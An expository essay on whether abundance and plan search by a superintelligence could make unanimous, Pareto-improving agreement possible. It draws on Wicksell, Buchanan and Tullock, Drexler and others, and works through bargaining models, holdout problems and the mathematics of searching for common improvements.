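# Whether abundance and search by a superintelligence could make unanimous agreement possible

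## What unanimous agreement would require

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers have proposed that it be allowed to act only in ways that every person accepts. This condition would protect each person from harm, because anyone could refuse, but it would also let any one of about eight billion people block any action. Hopeful writers expect that a superintelligence could create so much wealth, compensate would-be losers so well and search so many possible plans that most changes need not leave anyone worse off. Critics answer that no plan could suit everyone, because people care about rank, envy one another, sometimes wish one another harm and hold strong views about how others should live.

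Economists have studied the same condition since the 1890s, though for parliaments and taxpayers rather than an AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### The basic terms

A change from a baseline outcome b to another outcome x is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off than at the baseline, judged by each person's own preferences. In symbols, let u_i(x) stand for how highly person i ranks outcome x. Then u_i(x) ≥ u_i(b) for every person i, and u_i(x) > u_i(b) for at least one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Under a unanimity rule, an action goes ahead only if every person accepts it.

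Suppose three people live beside a coastal marsh, behind an old sea wall. Ana and Ben want to farm the land under the marsh, and Chloe makes her living fishing in it. They have four options, and each person scores all four by their own standards.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the wall and keep the marsh (life as it is today) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drain the marsh | 9 | 8 | 2 |
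| Drain the marsh and pay Chloe | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Let the wall fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are comparable only within a column. Ana prefers her 9 to her 7, but the table doesn't show whether her 9 is worth more than Chloe's 5.

With life today as the baseline, draining the marsh without paying Chloe is not a Pareto improvement, because her score falls from 4 to 2. Draining it and paying her is a Pareto improvement, because all three scores rise. Both options are on the frontier, because any move away from either hurts somebody. An option on the frontier can still be unacceptable, since Chloe would veto draining without payment.

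### Unanimity as a test

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed unanimity as a working rule for parliaments in *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, an 1896 essay published in English in 1958. He wanted taxation to meet the standard of an ordinary purchase, in which nobody pays more for a thing than he thinks it is worth. Under his scheme, as *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso 2026) describes it, parliament would vote on each new expenditure together with the taxes to pay for it, and the package would pass only with unanimous or nearly unanimous approval. The idea had a precedent in Sweden, where farmers had once held a right to veto new taxes.

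Wicksell's central claim was that any expenditure worth more than it costs can in theory win everyone's approval under some division of the bill. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) quotes this claim at length. Suppose a causeway costs 90 and is worth 60 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 20 to Chloe, for a total of 120. Equal taxes of 30 would leave Chloe 10 worse off, so she would vote no. But if each person pays three quarters of what the causeway is worth to them, taxes of 45, 30 and 15 cover the cost and leave all three better off. The same method works whenever total benefits exceed the cost. If the causeway cost 150, no division would work, because at least one person would have to pay more than their benefit.

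Wicksell concluded from this that if no division of the cost could win everyone's support, that failure was proof, and the only possible proof, that the project was not worth having. Thomas notes that Wicksell expected governments to take on more under his rule, because opposition would fade once people knew that nobody could impose costs on them without their agreement.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on the same foundation. They started from a problem in welfare economics, which judges whether policies make people better off. Many economists hold that they have no scientific way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. An economist who accepts this can call a change an improvement only if nobody loses. Since people reveal their preferences by what they choose, the evidence that nobody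 loses is that everybody agrees. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock therefore treat an economist's policy proposal as a hypothesis that the policy benefits everyone, which consensus supports and failure to reach consensus counts against.

Few changes help everyone directly, so the test depends on compensation, meaning a payment or benefit that actually reaches the would-be loser and leaves that person no worse off. A payment that somebody could make but does not is only potential compensation, and would not win Chloe's vote. Buchanan and Tullock use the stock example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. If the smoke does more damage than a filter costs, the neighbours and the firm would both agree to some scheme, such as a tax on the neighbouring owners that pays for the filter. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the harm was "only apparent" if no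 such scheme exists even when bargaining costs nothing.

### Why they thought it too costly

None of these economists recommended strict unanimity for everyday government. Wicksell settled for very large majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths, because a single refusal could block what almost everyone wanted. Another reason, in Filoso's summary, was that a veto encourages blackmail.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock turn the worry into a theory by asking how many members of a group of N a sensible person would require to agree before the group acts. The harm he can expect from decisions that others make against his interests falls as the required number rises, and reaches zero at N, when he can veto anything. But the time and effort of reaching agreement grow with the required number, and rise steeply close to N. The best rule minimizes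 the expected harm plus the time and effort, and for most public business it requires less than unanimity.

The steep rise near N comes from a change in bargaining position. When a proposal needs only 80 votes out of 100, the others can replace a member who demands too much, but when it needs all 100, each member's consent is indispensable and he can try to capture the entire gain in exchange for it. Buchanan and Tullock thought the costs of such bargaining "might approach infinity in groups of substantial size". They cite towns where a landowner who wants an exception to the zoning rules needs the consent of four fifths of the neighbouring owners. Getting 80 per cent to agree is far easier than getting 100, because the exception may pass without a neighbour who turns down a fair offer, leaving him with nothing.

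In the marsh example, the difficulty is agreeing on the size of Chloe's payment. The smallest payment she could accept leaves her at 4, and the largest that Ana and Ben could accept leaves one of them at 4. Every sum in between makes all three better off, but each party wants a different one, so each has a motive to hide how much they would settle for. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that any number of rational bargainers would eventually reach the frontier, though they might lose more in haggling than the agreement was worth. Buchanan and Tullock therefore see majority rule as a practical expedient. People who do not know which side of future votes they will be on could agree unanimously, in advance, to take ordinary decisions by something less than unanimity.

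They also expected people to insist on something close to a veto, and put up with the delays, where collective action could severely harm them, as when a government can redefine or confiscate property.

### An AI that needs everyone's consent

A superintelligence would be an extreme case of this kind, because an actor able to remake the whole world could do more damage to a person than any parliament could. The argument for a veto gets stronger as the actor's power grows. In the simplest version, the AI proposes a plan to everyone and carries it out only if everyone accepts. If anyone refuses, the AI either leaves the world as it would otherwise have been or proposes a different plan.

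Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two unanimity rules. The first allows any group of people who agree among themselves to go ahead. The second, which Buchanan and Tullock started from, requires the whole political body to authorise every action. Under the first rule, an AI could help a thousand willing people found a town without consulting anybody else. The dispute is about the second rule, which gives everyone alive a say over the town, including people who will never go near it.

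Supporters name three things that would make consent easier to get than it was for Wicksell's parliament. The first is more resources. The engineer Eric Drexler, who coined the word "Paretotopian" for this idea, asked in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as much to share. He argued that fighting over shares would then look foolish, since cooperation would be the safer way to end up better off. The second is paying the losers, which gets easier as resources grow, because a richer Ana and Ben can offer Chloe more and miss it less. The third is option search, which means looking through possible actions, and packages of actions, for one that everyone accepts. A superintelligence might examine an astronomical number of plans, compared with the handful of bills a legislature debates, and might find the equivalent of the table's third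 row in cases where people had only thought of the first two.

Drexler's own standard is looser than unanimity. His later essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes futures in which "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off". If one person in a thousand objected to a plan, there would be eight million objectors, and under a unanimity rule any one of them could stop it. Such a plan would easily pass under Wicksell's threshold of three quarters or seven eighths, but the people it overrode would lose the protection that unanimity was meant to give them.

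### An acceptable option and an actual yes

Writers on both sides often conflate two questions. The first is whether any option leaves nobody worse off, which depends only on what is possible and what people prefer, whether or not a vote takes place. The second is whether everyone would say yes when asked.

A person may refuse an option that would benefit them, most obviously to extract a better deal, but also because they do not understand the plan or do not believe the promises in it. In economics, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which Filoso discusses alongside Wicksell's rule, shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale in every case where both could gain. A house worth 60 to its owner and 70 to a buyer may stay unsold because the owner guesses that the buyer would pay up to 90 and holds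 out for 80. This result weakens Wicksell's claim that failure to agree proves a project worthless. So does Buchanan and Tullock's account of holdouts, in which a single voter can block a plan that would have benefited everyone, including that voter.

An AI might narrow this gap. If it knew both valuations, it could propose 65, and the owner would gain nothing by refusing, provided the AI would not return with a higher offer. It is much less clear that speed and intelligence alone would help, because a holdout's motive comes from the veto, which is just as valuable when proposals arrive quickly. One could also design the AI to skip the vote and act on its own estimate of what people prefer. Then only the first question would matter, but the AI's prediction that a person would not refuse would replace that person's right to refuse.

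Agreement can also be misleading, because people sometimes agree to things when they have been deceived or are desperate. Filoso reads Wicksell as holding that consent given under deprivation is void. On this reading, whether consent is valid depends partly on the position people start from.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The marsh table gave one Pareto improvement when the baseline was life as it is today. Suppose instead that nobody can repair the wall without outside help, so it will fail if the three do nothing. With the failed wall as the baseline, every other option is a Pareto improvement, including draining the marsh without paying Chloe. That would leave her at 2, half her present score, but it still counts as an improvement for her because the flood would leave her at 1.

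Or suppose that Ana and Ben drained the marsh last year without asking. The baseline is now the second row, and no improvement on it exists. Ana and Ben would lose by paying Chloe, and under a unanimity rule either of them could block the payment. The frontier is the same in all three cases, but the baseline changes which options pass and how strong each person's bargaining position is. The baseline also determines who pays in the factory example. Buchanan and Tullock have the neighbours pay for the filter because they take smoky air as the starting point. If they had started from clean air, the firm would have had to buy permission to emit smoke.

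Wicksell saw the difficulty and never resolved it. He thought it absurd to speak of "a just part of an unjust whole", so he wanted property distributed fairly, through inheritance taxes and land reform, before taxation by consent began. But those reforms impose losses on the rich, who would veto them. Johnson (2011), in *Wicksell and the Scandinavian and public choice traditions*, regrets that later economists associated him so closely with Pareto efficiency, because the association hides how much he cared about distribution. On Filoso's account, Wicksell's two chief heirs were the public finance economist Richard Musgrave, who accepted coercion to achieve a fair distribution, and Buchanan, who kept the requirement of consent but gave up the fair starting point.

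The possible baselines differ much more for a superintelligence. Drexler compares futures with the current state of the world, whereas the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, compares them with a world without superintelligence. These baselines would be nearly the same if life without superintelligence went on much as it does now. But under Dalrymple's baseline, someone who expects a world without superintelligence to end in catastrophe would have to count almost any survivable plan as an improvement, even one that left them far worse off than they are today.

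## The argument from abundance

Ana and Ben could afford to pay Chloe because the drained marsh was worth more to them than the fishing was to her. The argument from abundance applies the same reasoning to the whole world. If a superintelligence multiplied what there is to share, nearly any division would leave each person above the baseline, and people would have little reason to fight over the exact shares.

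### Two parties and a growing total

Drexler's 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, makes the case with two parties, A and B, who divide one resource that stands for wealth in general. Each starts with 0.5. The total is 1, so A can gain only what B loses.

Suppose A and B each hold 0.5, and the total grows from 1 to 1.5. An equal split gives each party 0.75, which is a Pareto improvement. But if A takes 90%, B ends up with 0.15, less than a third of what B had before. If the total instead grows to 1,000 and A takes 90%, B still gets 100, which is 200 times B's original holding, so even this unequal split is a Pareto improvement.

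If two parties each start with 0.5 and the total grows to T, each gains from any share larger than 0.5/T. When T is 1.5, each needs more than a third, so both gain only if the split is fairly even. When T is 1,000, each needs just over 0.05%, so almost any split benefits both. Drexler calls the region where all parties gain enormously "Paretotopia", a blend of "Pareto" and "utopia".

So an acceptable option exists, at least if A and B care only about their own holdings. They may still not settle on one, because A prefers 900 to 500.

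### What a larger share is worth

Drexler answers that A has little to gain by insisting. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of a party's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. For A, going from 0.5 to an equal share of 500 adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Going from 500 to 900 adds only ln(1.8), or about 0.6. The equal split therefore gives A 92% of the satisfaction it could gain from a successful grab. When the total is only 1.5, the equal split adds just 0.4, and a successful grab would more than double that gain.

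But the extra 0.6 is the same in both cases, so under logarithmic utility, growth doesn't reduce the value of a larger share. Growth raises the value of what A gets from a fair deal, and so raises what A could lose if an attempt to take more fails. Drexler therefore adds that "greed brings risk", since a party that tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance.

He puts no number on the risk, but the model implies how high it must be to deter a grab. Suppose that a failed grab leaves both parties where they started, at 0.5. With a total of 1.5, A does better by grabbing unless the chance of failure is above 59%. With a total of 1,000, that threshold falls to 8%. If failure meant a war that destroyed 99% of what A has today, the thresholds would be about 10% and 5%. A ruinous war is a strong deterrent even without much growth, so abundance matters most when failure is mild. Failure is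 mild under a unanimity rule, because when a demand is refused, the parties lose their gains but keep what they already have.

Drexler thinks real people are less greedy than logarithmic utility implies. His 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares doubling an income of $100,000 with doubling a windfall of $100 million. Logarithmic utility makes the two equally attractive, but most people would care far more about the first, at least when judging both from their current circumstances. If he is right, the temptation to grab is less than 0.6.

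There is little historical evidence either way, because nobody has bargained over a thousandfold gain. If the world economy grows about 3.5% a year, the rate Drexler gives, a thousandfold expansion takes 200 years, so people making decisions today ignore it. He expects AI to bring one that large within the period decision-makers plan for. In 2018 he advised drafting agreements early, so that governments would have something to turn to once such growth became believable.

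Timing could also weaken the argument. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful scenarios, lists among the argument's assumptions that people believe in the abundance before it arrives. It also raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position in the meantime. A party that expects the shares to be fixed soon and permanently may fight harder now.

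The model also leaves out security. If A can turn 900 units of wealth into weapons, B may be richer with 100 and still worse off by B's own preferences. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the claim that well-designed defences could make one party's wealth harmless to everyone else. He believes this, but leaves most of the case for it to other work.

### From two parties to eight billion

The argument for two parties is hard to extend to the whole world population. With two parties, nobody can do more than double an equal share, so the extra gain from demanding more than that share is at most ln(2), or about 0.7. One person among eight billion can demand far more. Someone who refuses to consent unless they receive a millionth of the world's total is demanding 8,000 times an equal share, which would add about 9.0 to the 6.9 that an equal share is worth. By the same reasoning as before,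 the demand is worth making unless the chance of failure is above 57%.

One holdout's demand would be easy to grant, since everyone else would give up only a millionth of what they have. But a million people could make the same demand, and together they would claim everything. Diminishing returns therefore don't remove the holdout problem that Buchanan and Tullock described, and in a large population the temptation to hold out may be much greater than Drexler's figures suggest. A single firm offer from the AI would help more than further growth.

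Drexler can accept this because he is mainly concerned with parties able to fight, such as states. His standard of gains for almost everyone fits this concern, because a handful of dissatisfied people can't start a world war. Gains for almost everyone may therefore be enough for peace, though not for unanimous agreement.

### A small share of a very large output

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors, Dafoe and Flynn, argue that growth could let a society "nearly max out" many values at once for a small fraction of its income. They have in mind satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. Their example, in the section "Cornucopia", is an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay every human being $40,000 a year.

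Giving each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 would cost $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6.1 quadrillion, or $800,000 per person. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates and $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would have to grow to about 75 times its 2017 size on the first measure and 48 times on the second, which agrees with the paper's "factor of 50 to 75". Output per person has risen since 2017, so the multiple from today is somewhat lower. After Drexler's thousandfold growth, the same income would take less than 0.4% of output.

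Growth of this size would take about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that human-level machine intelligence could bring a doubling every year, or even every month. One weakness of the calculation is that it covers only the cash, although the 5% is also supposed to provide futuristic healthcare and entertainment. Those would have to be very cheap, or people would have to buy them out of the $40,000.

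On this view, how much generosity there is matters much less than whether there is any. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its income to foreigners changes little, but a rich enough state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life with the same 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues call the minimum they hope for "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. They illustrate it with a planner who cares mostly about what shoppers want and only slightly about farm animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once the country is rich enough, even slight concern for the animals leads the planner to discourage factory farming, but a planner with no concern for them would never do so.

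*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that the world's billionaires could earn $800 billion a year from their fortunes and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as a warning that great wealth does not make people much more altruistic. The cornucopia argument can work without greater altruism, but it requires the givers to receive much of the world's income. For 6% of their income to cover 5% of world output, they would have to receive five sixths of that output. After thousandfold growth, a sixteenth would be enough, provided that the money went to everyone and not to the donors' favourite causes.

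Bostrom and colleagues limit the claim to values that have "no direct opposition" and that go unfulfilled today only because resources are short. A person who wants a large telescope competes with other people only for money, so growth can satisfy them all. But growth cannot satisfy both a person who wants a neighbour's temple closed and the neighbour who wants it open.

The parties also have a reason to agree early. Nobody yet knows who will control the first superintelligence, so sharing the gains would work like insurance. Suppose ten parties hold 1 unit each and expect the total to grow from 10 to 10,000. If they agree to share equally, each ends up with 1,000, a gain of 6.9 in logarithmic terms. If one winner takes all the growth, and each party has a one-in-ten chance of winning, the expected gain is only 0.9. All ten should therefore sign now, although the eventual winner will regret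 it. The argument weakens once one party becomes the clear favourite.

### What AI companies promise

The heads of AI companies have offered the public a looser version of these arguments, often under the name "radical abundance". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said the most about conflict. In the account he gave Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, AI helps to develop fusion, better batteries or superconductors, which makes energy almost free. Cheap energy is then used to turn seawater into drinking water and rocket fuel, and the fuel makes it possible to mine asteroids. Hassabis regards limited resources as "a major source of conflict", so he expects abundance to remove much of the reason to fight.

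Perrigo objected that land is finite and that somebody would still get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power, and said that politics would have to deal with that. In February, he told Fortune (2026) that he still expected radical abundance to follow a turbulent decade of transition.

Other leaders put more weight on sharing. Zuckerberg writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that the coming abundance "can be shared by everyone". OpenAI's *Our principles* aims for a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", and adds that governments may need to consider new economic models to get there. In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted high incomes for all and better healthcare than billionaires get now, but *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare* (Puri, 2026) reports that he was unsure the benefits would be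 distributed fairly. That summer, the investor Vinod Khosla had qualified a similar forecast by Musk, saying that money would stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

These statements describe potential compensation. Their claim that there will be enough to go round is probably true if the technology does what its makers expect, but a voter with a veto would want to know who is going to pay, and what happens if they don't. A few proposals are more specific. OpenAI's global affairs team suggested public wealth funds and shorter working weeks in a policy paper. Its critics saw it as a cover for avoiding regulation, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose giving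 people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. Their plan suits a unanimity rule better than a promise of future taxes does, because no present owner has to give anything up and everyone could hold the asset before the growth began.

### People who always want twice as much

The argument so far depends on diminishing returns. Some preferences may instead be linear in resources, which means that twice as much is always twice as good and no amount is ever enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a person who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, and another who wants to own galaxies the way a collector wants stamps.

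Drexler's model gives different results for such people. The table compares an equal split with a 90% grab, again assuming that a failed grab leaves both parties at 0.5. The last column gives the chance of failure above which the equal split is the better choice.

| Total | Preferences | Gain from an equal split | Extra gain from taking 90% | Chance of failure that deters a grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
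| 1.5 | Logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 1,000 | Logarithmic | 6.9 | 0.59 | 8% |
| 1.5 | Linear | 0.25 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 1,000 | Linear | 499.5 | 400 | 44% |

Growth reduces the temptation a little even for people with linear preferences, but the last figure stays at about 44% no matter how large the total becomes. With logarithmic preferences it keeps falling, to about 4% if the total reaches a million. The insurance argument also fails, because any of the ten parties above with linear preferences would be indifferent between a guaranteed 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of taking all the growth.

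However, linear preferences don't make a Pareto improvement any harder to find. Someone who wants to own galaxies is still better off with 100 units than with 0.5. But they have no reason to accept 100 when 900 might be available, so the difficulty is getting them to agree.

Agreement can be harder to reach if the alternative is a contest rather than life as it is today. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values can often expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight, but this depends on how confident each is of winning. For example, if A and B would fight over 1,000 units, the loser would keep 0.5, and each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, then with linear preferences each would demand about 600, and no split could satisfy both. With logarithmic preferences each would settle for about 48, leaving more than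 900 units to bargain over.

Hardly anyone today behaves as if they have linear preferences, but this may be a poor guide to how many people have them. A woman might enjoy ordinary comforts with diminishing returns and also have a faint wish, linear in resources, for monuments to her family. If her satisfaction is ln(x) + y/100,000, where x and y are the dollars she spends each year on comforts and monuments, then another dollar of comforts is worth 1/x to her and another dollar of monuments is always worth 1/100,000. She therefore buys only comforts until she is spending $100,000 a year on them, and puts every further dollar into monuments. Nobody would guess that she cared about monuments if her income were $50,000 a year, but they would take 99.9% of her budget if it were $100 million.

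Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that, in general, once people are rich enough to satisfy the wants that a limited amount can satisfy, they will spend their money on whichever want is slowest to be satisfied. That want could be altruistic, but it could just as well be selfish or ideological. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, abundance would settle quarrels over the first kind of want but leave rich people competing for what they can never get enough of, which weakens the argument from abundance.

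Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* reaches a similar conclusion and calls linear preferences plausible, though it is "massively uncertain" about what people will want in the long run. It also describes an alternative that fits present behaviour: people divide their money between different kinds of goods in fixed proportions, however rich they become. The woman with the monuments would then spend the same small percentage on them at every income. The billionaires' 6% doesn't settle the matter, because it shows how little they give away but not how quickly extra money kept for themselves loses its value to them.

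A few people with linear preferences might not matter much to Drexler's argument, because everyone else could keep them in check. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds this reply only partly convincing. Such people have reasons to trade while there are spare resources, but they eventually want the resources that others are using, including the space those others live in. Under a unanimity rule, the others could refuse to give that up. But they also could not outvote the people with linear preferences, and would need their consent to any plan for the remaining resources.

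## The argument from search

Abundance makes it cheaper to pay Chloe, but somebody still has to think of draining the marsh and paying her. Supporters of option search hope that a superintelligence would find such plans for the whole world. (No search can succeed if no acceptable option exists, as some critics believe.)

The AI's search method matters much more than its speed. In a population of billions, trying more options does almost nothing to help find one that everyone accepts. Using knowledge of what people want, or bundling decisions so that each person's gains outweigh their losses, can help a great deal, but only under assumptions that often fail.

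### Trying options at random

Suppose the AI picks options at random, and each of the world's 8.2 billion people prefers a random option to the baseline with probability one half, independently of everyone else. The chance that all of them prefer it is (1/2)^8,200,000,000, so the expected number of tries is 2^8,200,000,000, a number with about 2.5 billion digits. Even a group of 266 people would need about 10^80 tries on average, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

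Proposing better options doesn't make the search practical. Even if each person has a 99% chance of accepting a random option, the expected number of tries has 36 million digits. In general, if each person has a small probability q of refusing, finding an option that all N people accept takes about e^(qN) tries. An AI that could examine 10^30 options would succeed only if each person's chance of refusing were below about one in 120 million.

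The calculation wrongly assumes that people's tastes are unrelated. Nearly everyone would welcome a cheap cure for a common disease and object to a poisoned river. A more realistic model treats a person's reaction to an option as the sum of two numbers, one for how good the option is in general, which is the same for everybody, and one for personal taste. Both numbers follow the same bell curve centred on zero, so each person still likes a random option exactly half the time.

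Everybody likes an option if its general quality exceeds the largest of the 8.2 billion personal disappointments. The general quality and the disappointments all come from the same curve, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance that the general quality is the largest is one in 8,200,000,001. The expected number of tries has fallen from a number with 2.5 billion digits to about 8.2 billion, which a superintelligence could probably manage.

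Opposed tastes increase the number of tries a search needs. If one of the 8.2 billion people tends to dislike whatever the others like, because general quality counts against an option for that person, the expected number of tries rises to about 67 billion billion. With a thousand such people, the expected number has more than 7,000 digits. A tiny number of people with opposed interests can therefore make a blind search hopeless, even when shared interests among everyone else would have made it feasible.

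### Following people's preferences

An AI that knew how each person would respond to small changes could work out which combination of changes to make.

We can describe an outcome x by a long list of adjustable quantities, such as a tax rate or the number of boats in a harbour. Suppose preferences are smooth, meaning that a small adjustment changes how well off a person is by a small, roughly proportional amount. Person i's gradient, ∇u_i(x), lists how fast that person gains or loses as each quantity rises. A small move in direction v benefits person i if ∇u_i(x)·v > 0, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

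The German mathematician Paul Gordan proved a theorem in 1873 that applies directly to this problem. At any outcome x, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some direction v benefits everyone, so that ∇u_i(x)·v > 0 for every person i.
- Some weights λ_i, none of them negative and not all of them zero, make the gradients cancel, so that Σ λ_i ∇u_i(x) = 0.

Sampaio (2025) proves the equivalent result for quantities that several parties want to reduce in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*. The two statements can't both hold, because if v benefited everyone, the weighted sum of their gains would be positive, but cancelling gradients would make it zero.

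When the gradients don't cancel, the AI can find a direction that benefits everyone by calculating the shortest weighted average of people's gradients. If that direction didn't benefit Ben, giving his gradient slightly more weight would produce a shorter average, but this average is already the shortest. Sampaio uses its length to measure how far a situation is from the point where no common improvement remains.

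Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to settle how late the street lights stay on and how many boats may moor in the harbour.

| Change | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more hour of street lighting | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| One more mooring | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Any two of them could agree on a change. Ana and Ben would both gain from one more hour and two more moorings, Ana and Chloe from one more hour and two fewer moorings, and Ben and Chloe from one less hour. But no change benefits all three, because each row adds up to zero. With equal weights the gradients cancel, so the third person loses whatever the other two gain.

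The chance that a common improvement exists depends on how many things can be adjusted. If gradients point in random directions, a formula that the mathematician J. G. Wendel published in 1962 gives this chance. For three people and two adjustable quantities, it is 75%. An even chance requires one adjustable quantity for every two people, or 4.1 billion for the whole world. With a million fewer quantities, the chance falls below one in 10^100. A government can adjust perhaps thousands of policies, so it shouldn't expect to find a common improvement among them by luck.

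Private goods solve this problem because they supply one adjustable quantity per person. Suppose each person has an income, always wants more of it, and doesn't mind what anyone else gets. The entry for Ana's income is then positive in her gradient and zero in everyone else's, so the weighted sum for that entry can be zero only if Ana's weight is zero. The same holds for everyone else, so the gradients could cancel only if all the weights were zero, which the theorem rules out. A direction that benefits everyone must therefore exist.

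This proof is less impressive than it looks, because the direction it guarantees may amount to giving everybody more money. That works only while there are unclaimed resources to hand out, so the argument from search depends here on the argument from abundance.

If total income is fixed, only directions that stay within the budget count. *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (2014) gives the general condition for limited options, building on work by the mathematician Stephen Smale. For incomes, the condition reduces to Wicksell's test. If the numbers in the village table are the pounds each person would pay for a change, or would want in return for accepting it, each row still adds up to zero, so there is no gain to share. But if Ana valued another hour of light at £3, she could pay Ben and Chloe £1.25 each, and all three would gain.

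For a costless change, the total only has to differ from zero, because if it is negative, the village can make the opposite change and share the gain. The totals are very unlikely to be zero for every adjustable quantity in the world at once, so a directed search with payments should nearly always find something, although the gain may be small.

That is the best case for search, and each of its assumptions can fail. If people mind what others receive, the gradients can cancel even when everyone has an income. Opening or closing a temple isn't a small adjustment, and for some people no amount of income would make up for it. The AI also has to know the gradients. In the one dispute scenario that *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested, an AI inferred negotiators' preferences with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators. But unanimity leaves very little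 room for error. An AI that judged correctly for 99.9% of the world's people would still propose changes that harmed 8.2 million.

### Combining many decisions

A person who loses from one decision may gain from the next. The British economist John Hicks argued in 1941 that a society which consistently made efficient changes would probably leave almost everyone better off, given enough time. *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria* (Polinsky, 1972) analyzed multiple changes in a general probabilistic framework and discussed a "quasi-Paretian criterion". On this approach, a superintelligence would put hundreds of decisions into one package and ask people to accept or refuse the whole.

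Suppose the package contains m independent decisions, each of which changes a person's welfare by an amount with positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. The whole package then has a mean gain of mμ and a standard deviation of σ√m. Since the mean grows faster than the standard deviation, the share of people who lose shrinks as the package gets bigger. If the totals follow a bell curve, that share is Φ(−√m·μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z.

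The table takes σ to be three times μ, so a single decision harms more than a third of the population.

| Decisions in the package | Share of people who lose | Expected losers among 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3.0 billion |
| 9 | 16% | 1.3 billion |
| 36 | 2.3% | 190 million |
| 100 | 0.04% | 3.5 million |
| 225 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |
| 361 | 0.00000001% | just under 1 |

About 360 decisions therefore bring the expected number of losers below one. The chance that somebody loses is still over 60% then, and reducing it to 1% takes about 440 decisions. The required number grows with the square of σ/μ, so if the spread were ten times the mean, the package would need about 4,000 decisions, which still seems small compared with a number that has 2.5 billion digits.

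The result depends heavily on a person's results being independent from one decision to the next. Someone who loses from one decision often loses from the next for the same reason. Chloe, for example, might lose from draining the marsh, closing the harbour and taxing boats because she fishes for a living. If ρ is the correlation between a person's results on any two decisions, the standard deviation of the total becomes σ√(m(1 + (m − 1)ρ)). In a large package this grows as fast as the mean, and the share of losers levels off at Φ(−μ/(σ√ρ)).

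With σ = 3μ and a correlation of 0.01, about 3.5 million people lose no matter how many decisions the AI adds, and 1.2 billion lose if the correlation is 0.1. The expected number of losers falls below one only if the correlation is under about 0.003, and real policies seem very unlikely to be that weakly correlated.

The bell curve describes ordinary totals well, but the calculation also relies on its far tail, more than six standard deviations below the mean, where a rare disaster can matter more than everything else. Suppose each decision gives each person a one-in-a-million risk of a loss 1,000 times as large as the mean gain. This risk fits the table's assumptions, because it barely changes the mean and accounts for only a ninth of the variance when σ = 3μ. But over 360 decisions it would strike nearly 3 million people, and their other gains would cover only about a third of the loss,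 whereas under the bell curve only one person would end up worse off.

In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, a draft paper for a 2012 conference, Zerbe and Scott simulated packages of up to 100 public projects in populations of up to 100,000. Each project's benefits exceeded its costs. A random group of people shared the benefits, and everyone paid through taxes. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people had come out ahead, but adding more projects hardly raised that figure. The remaining 10% were mostly the rich. Under the American income tax rates in the model, the top tenth paid about 70% of the costs and received no more than anyone else, so their losses were correlated. When everyone paid the same tax, the share of people who came out ahead rose quickly to 100% in most simulations.

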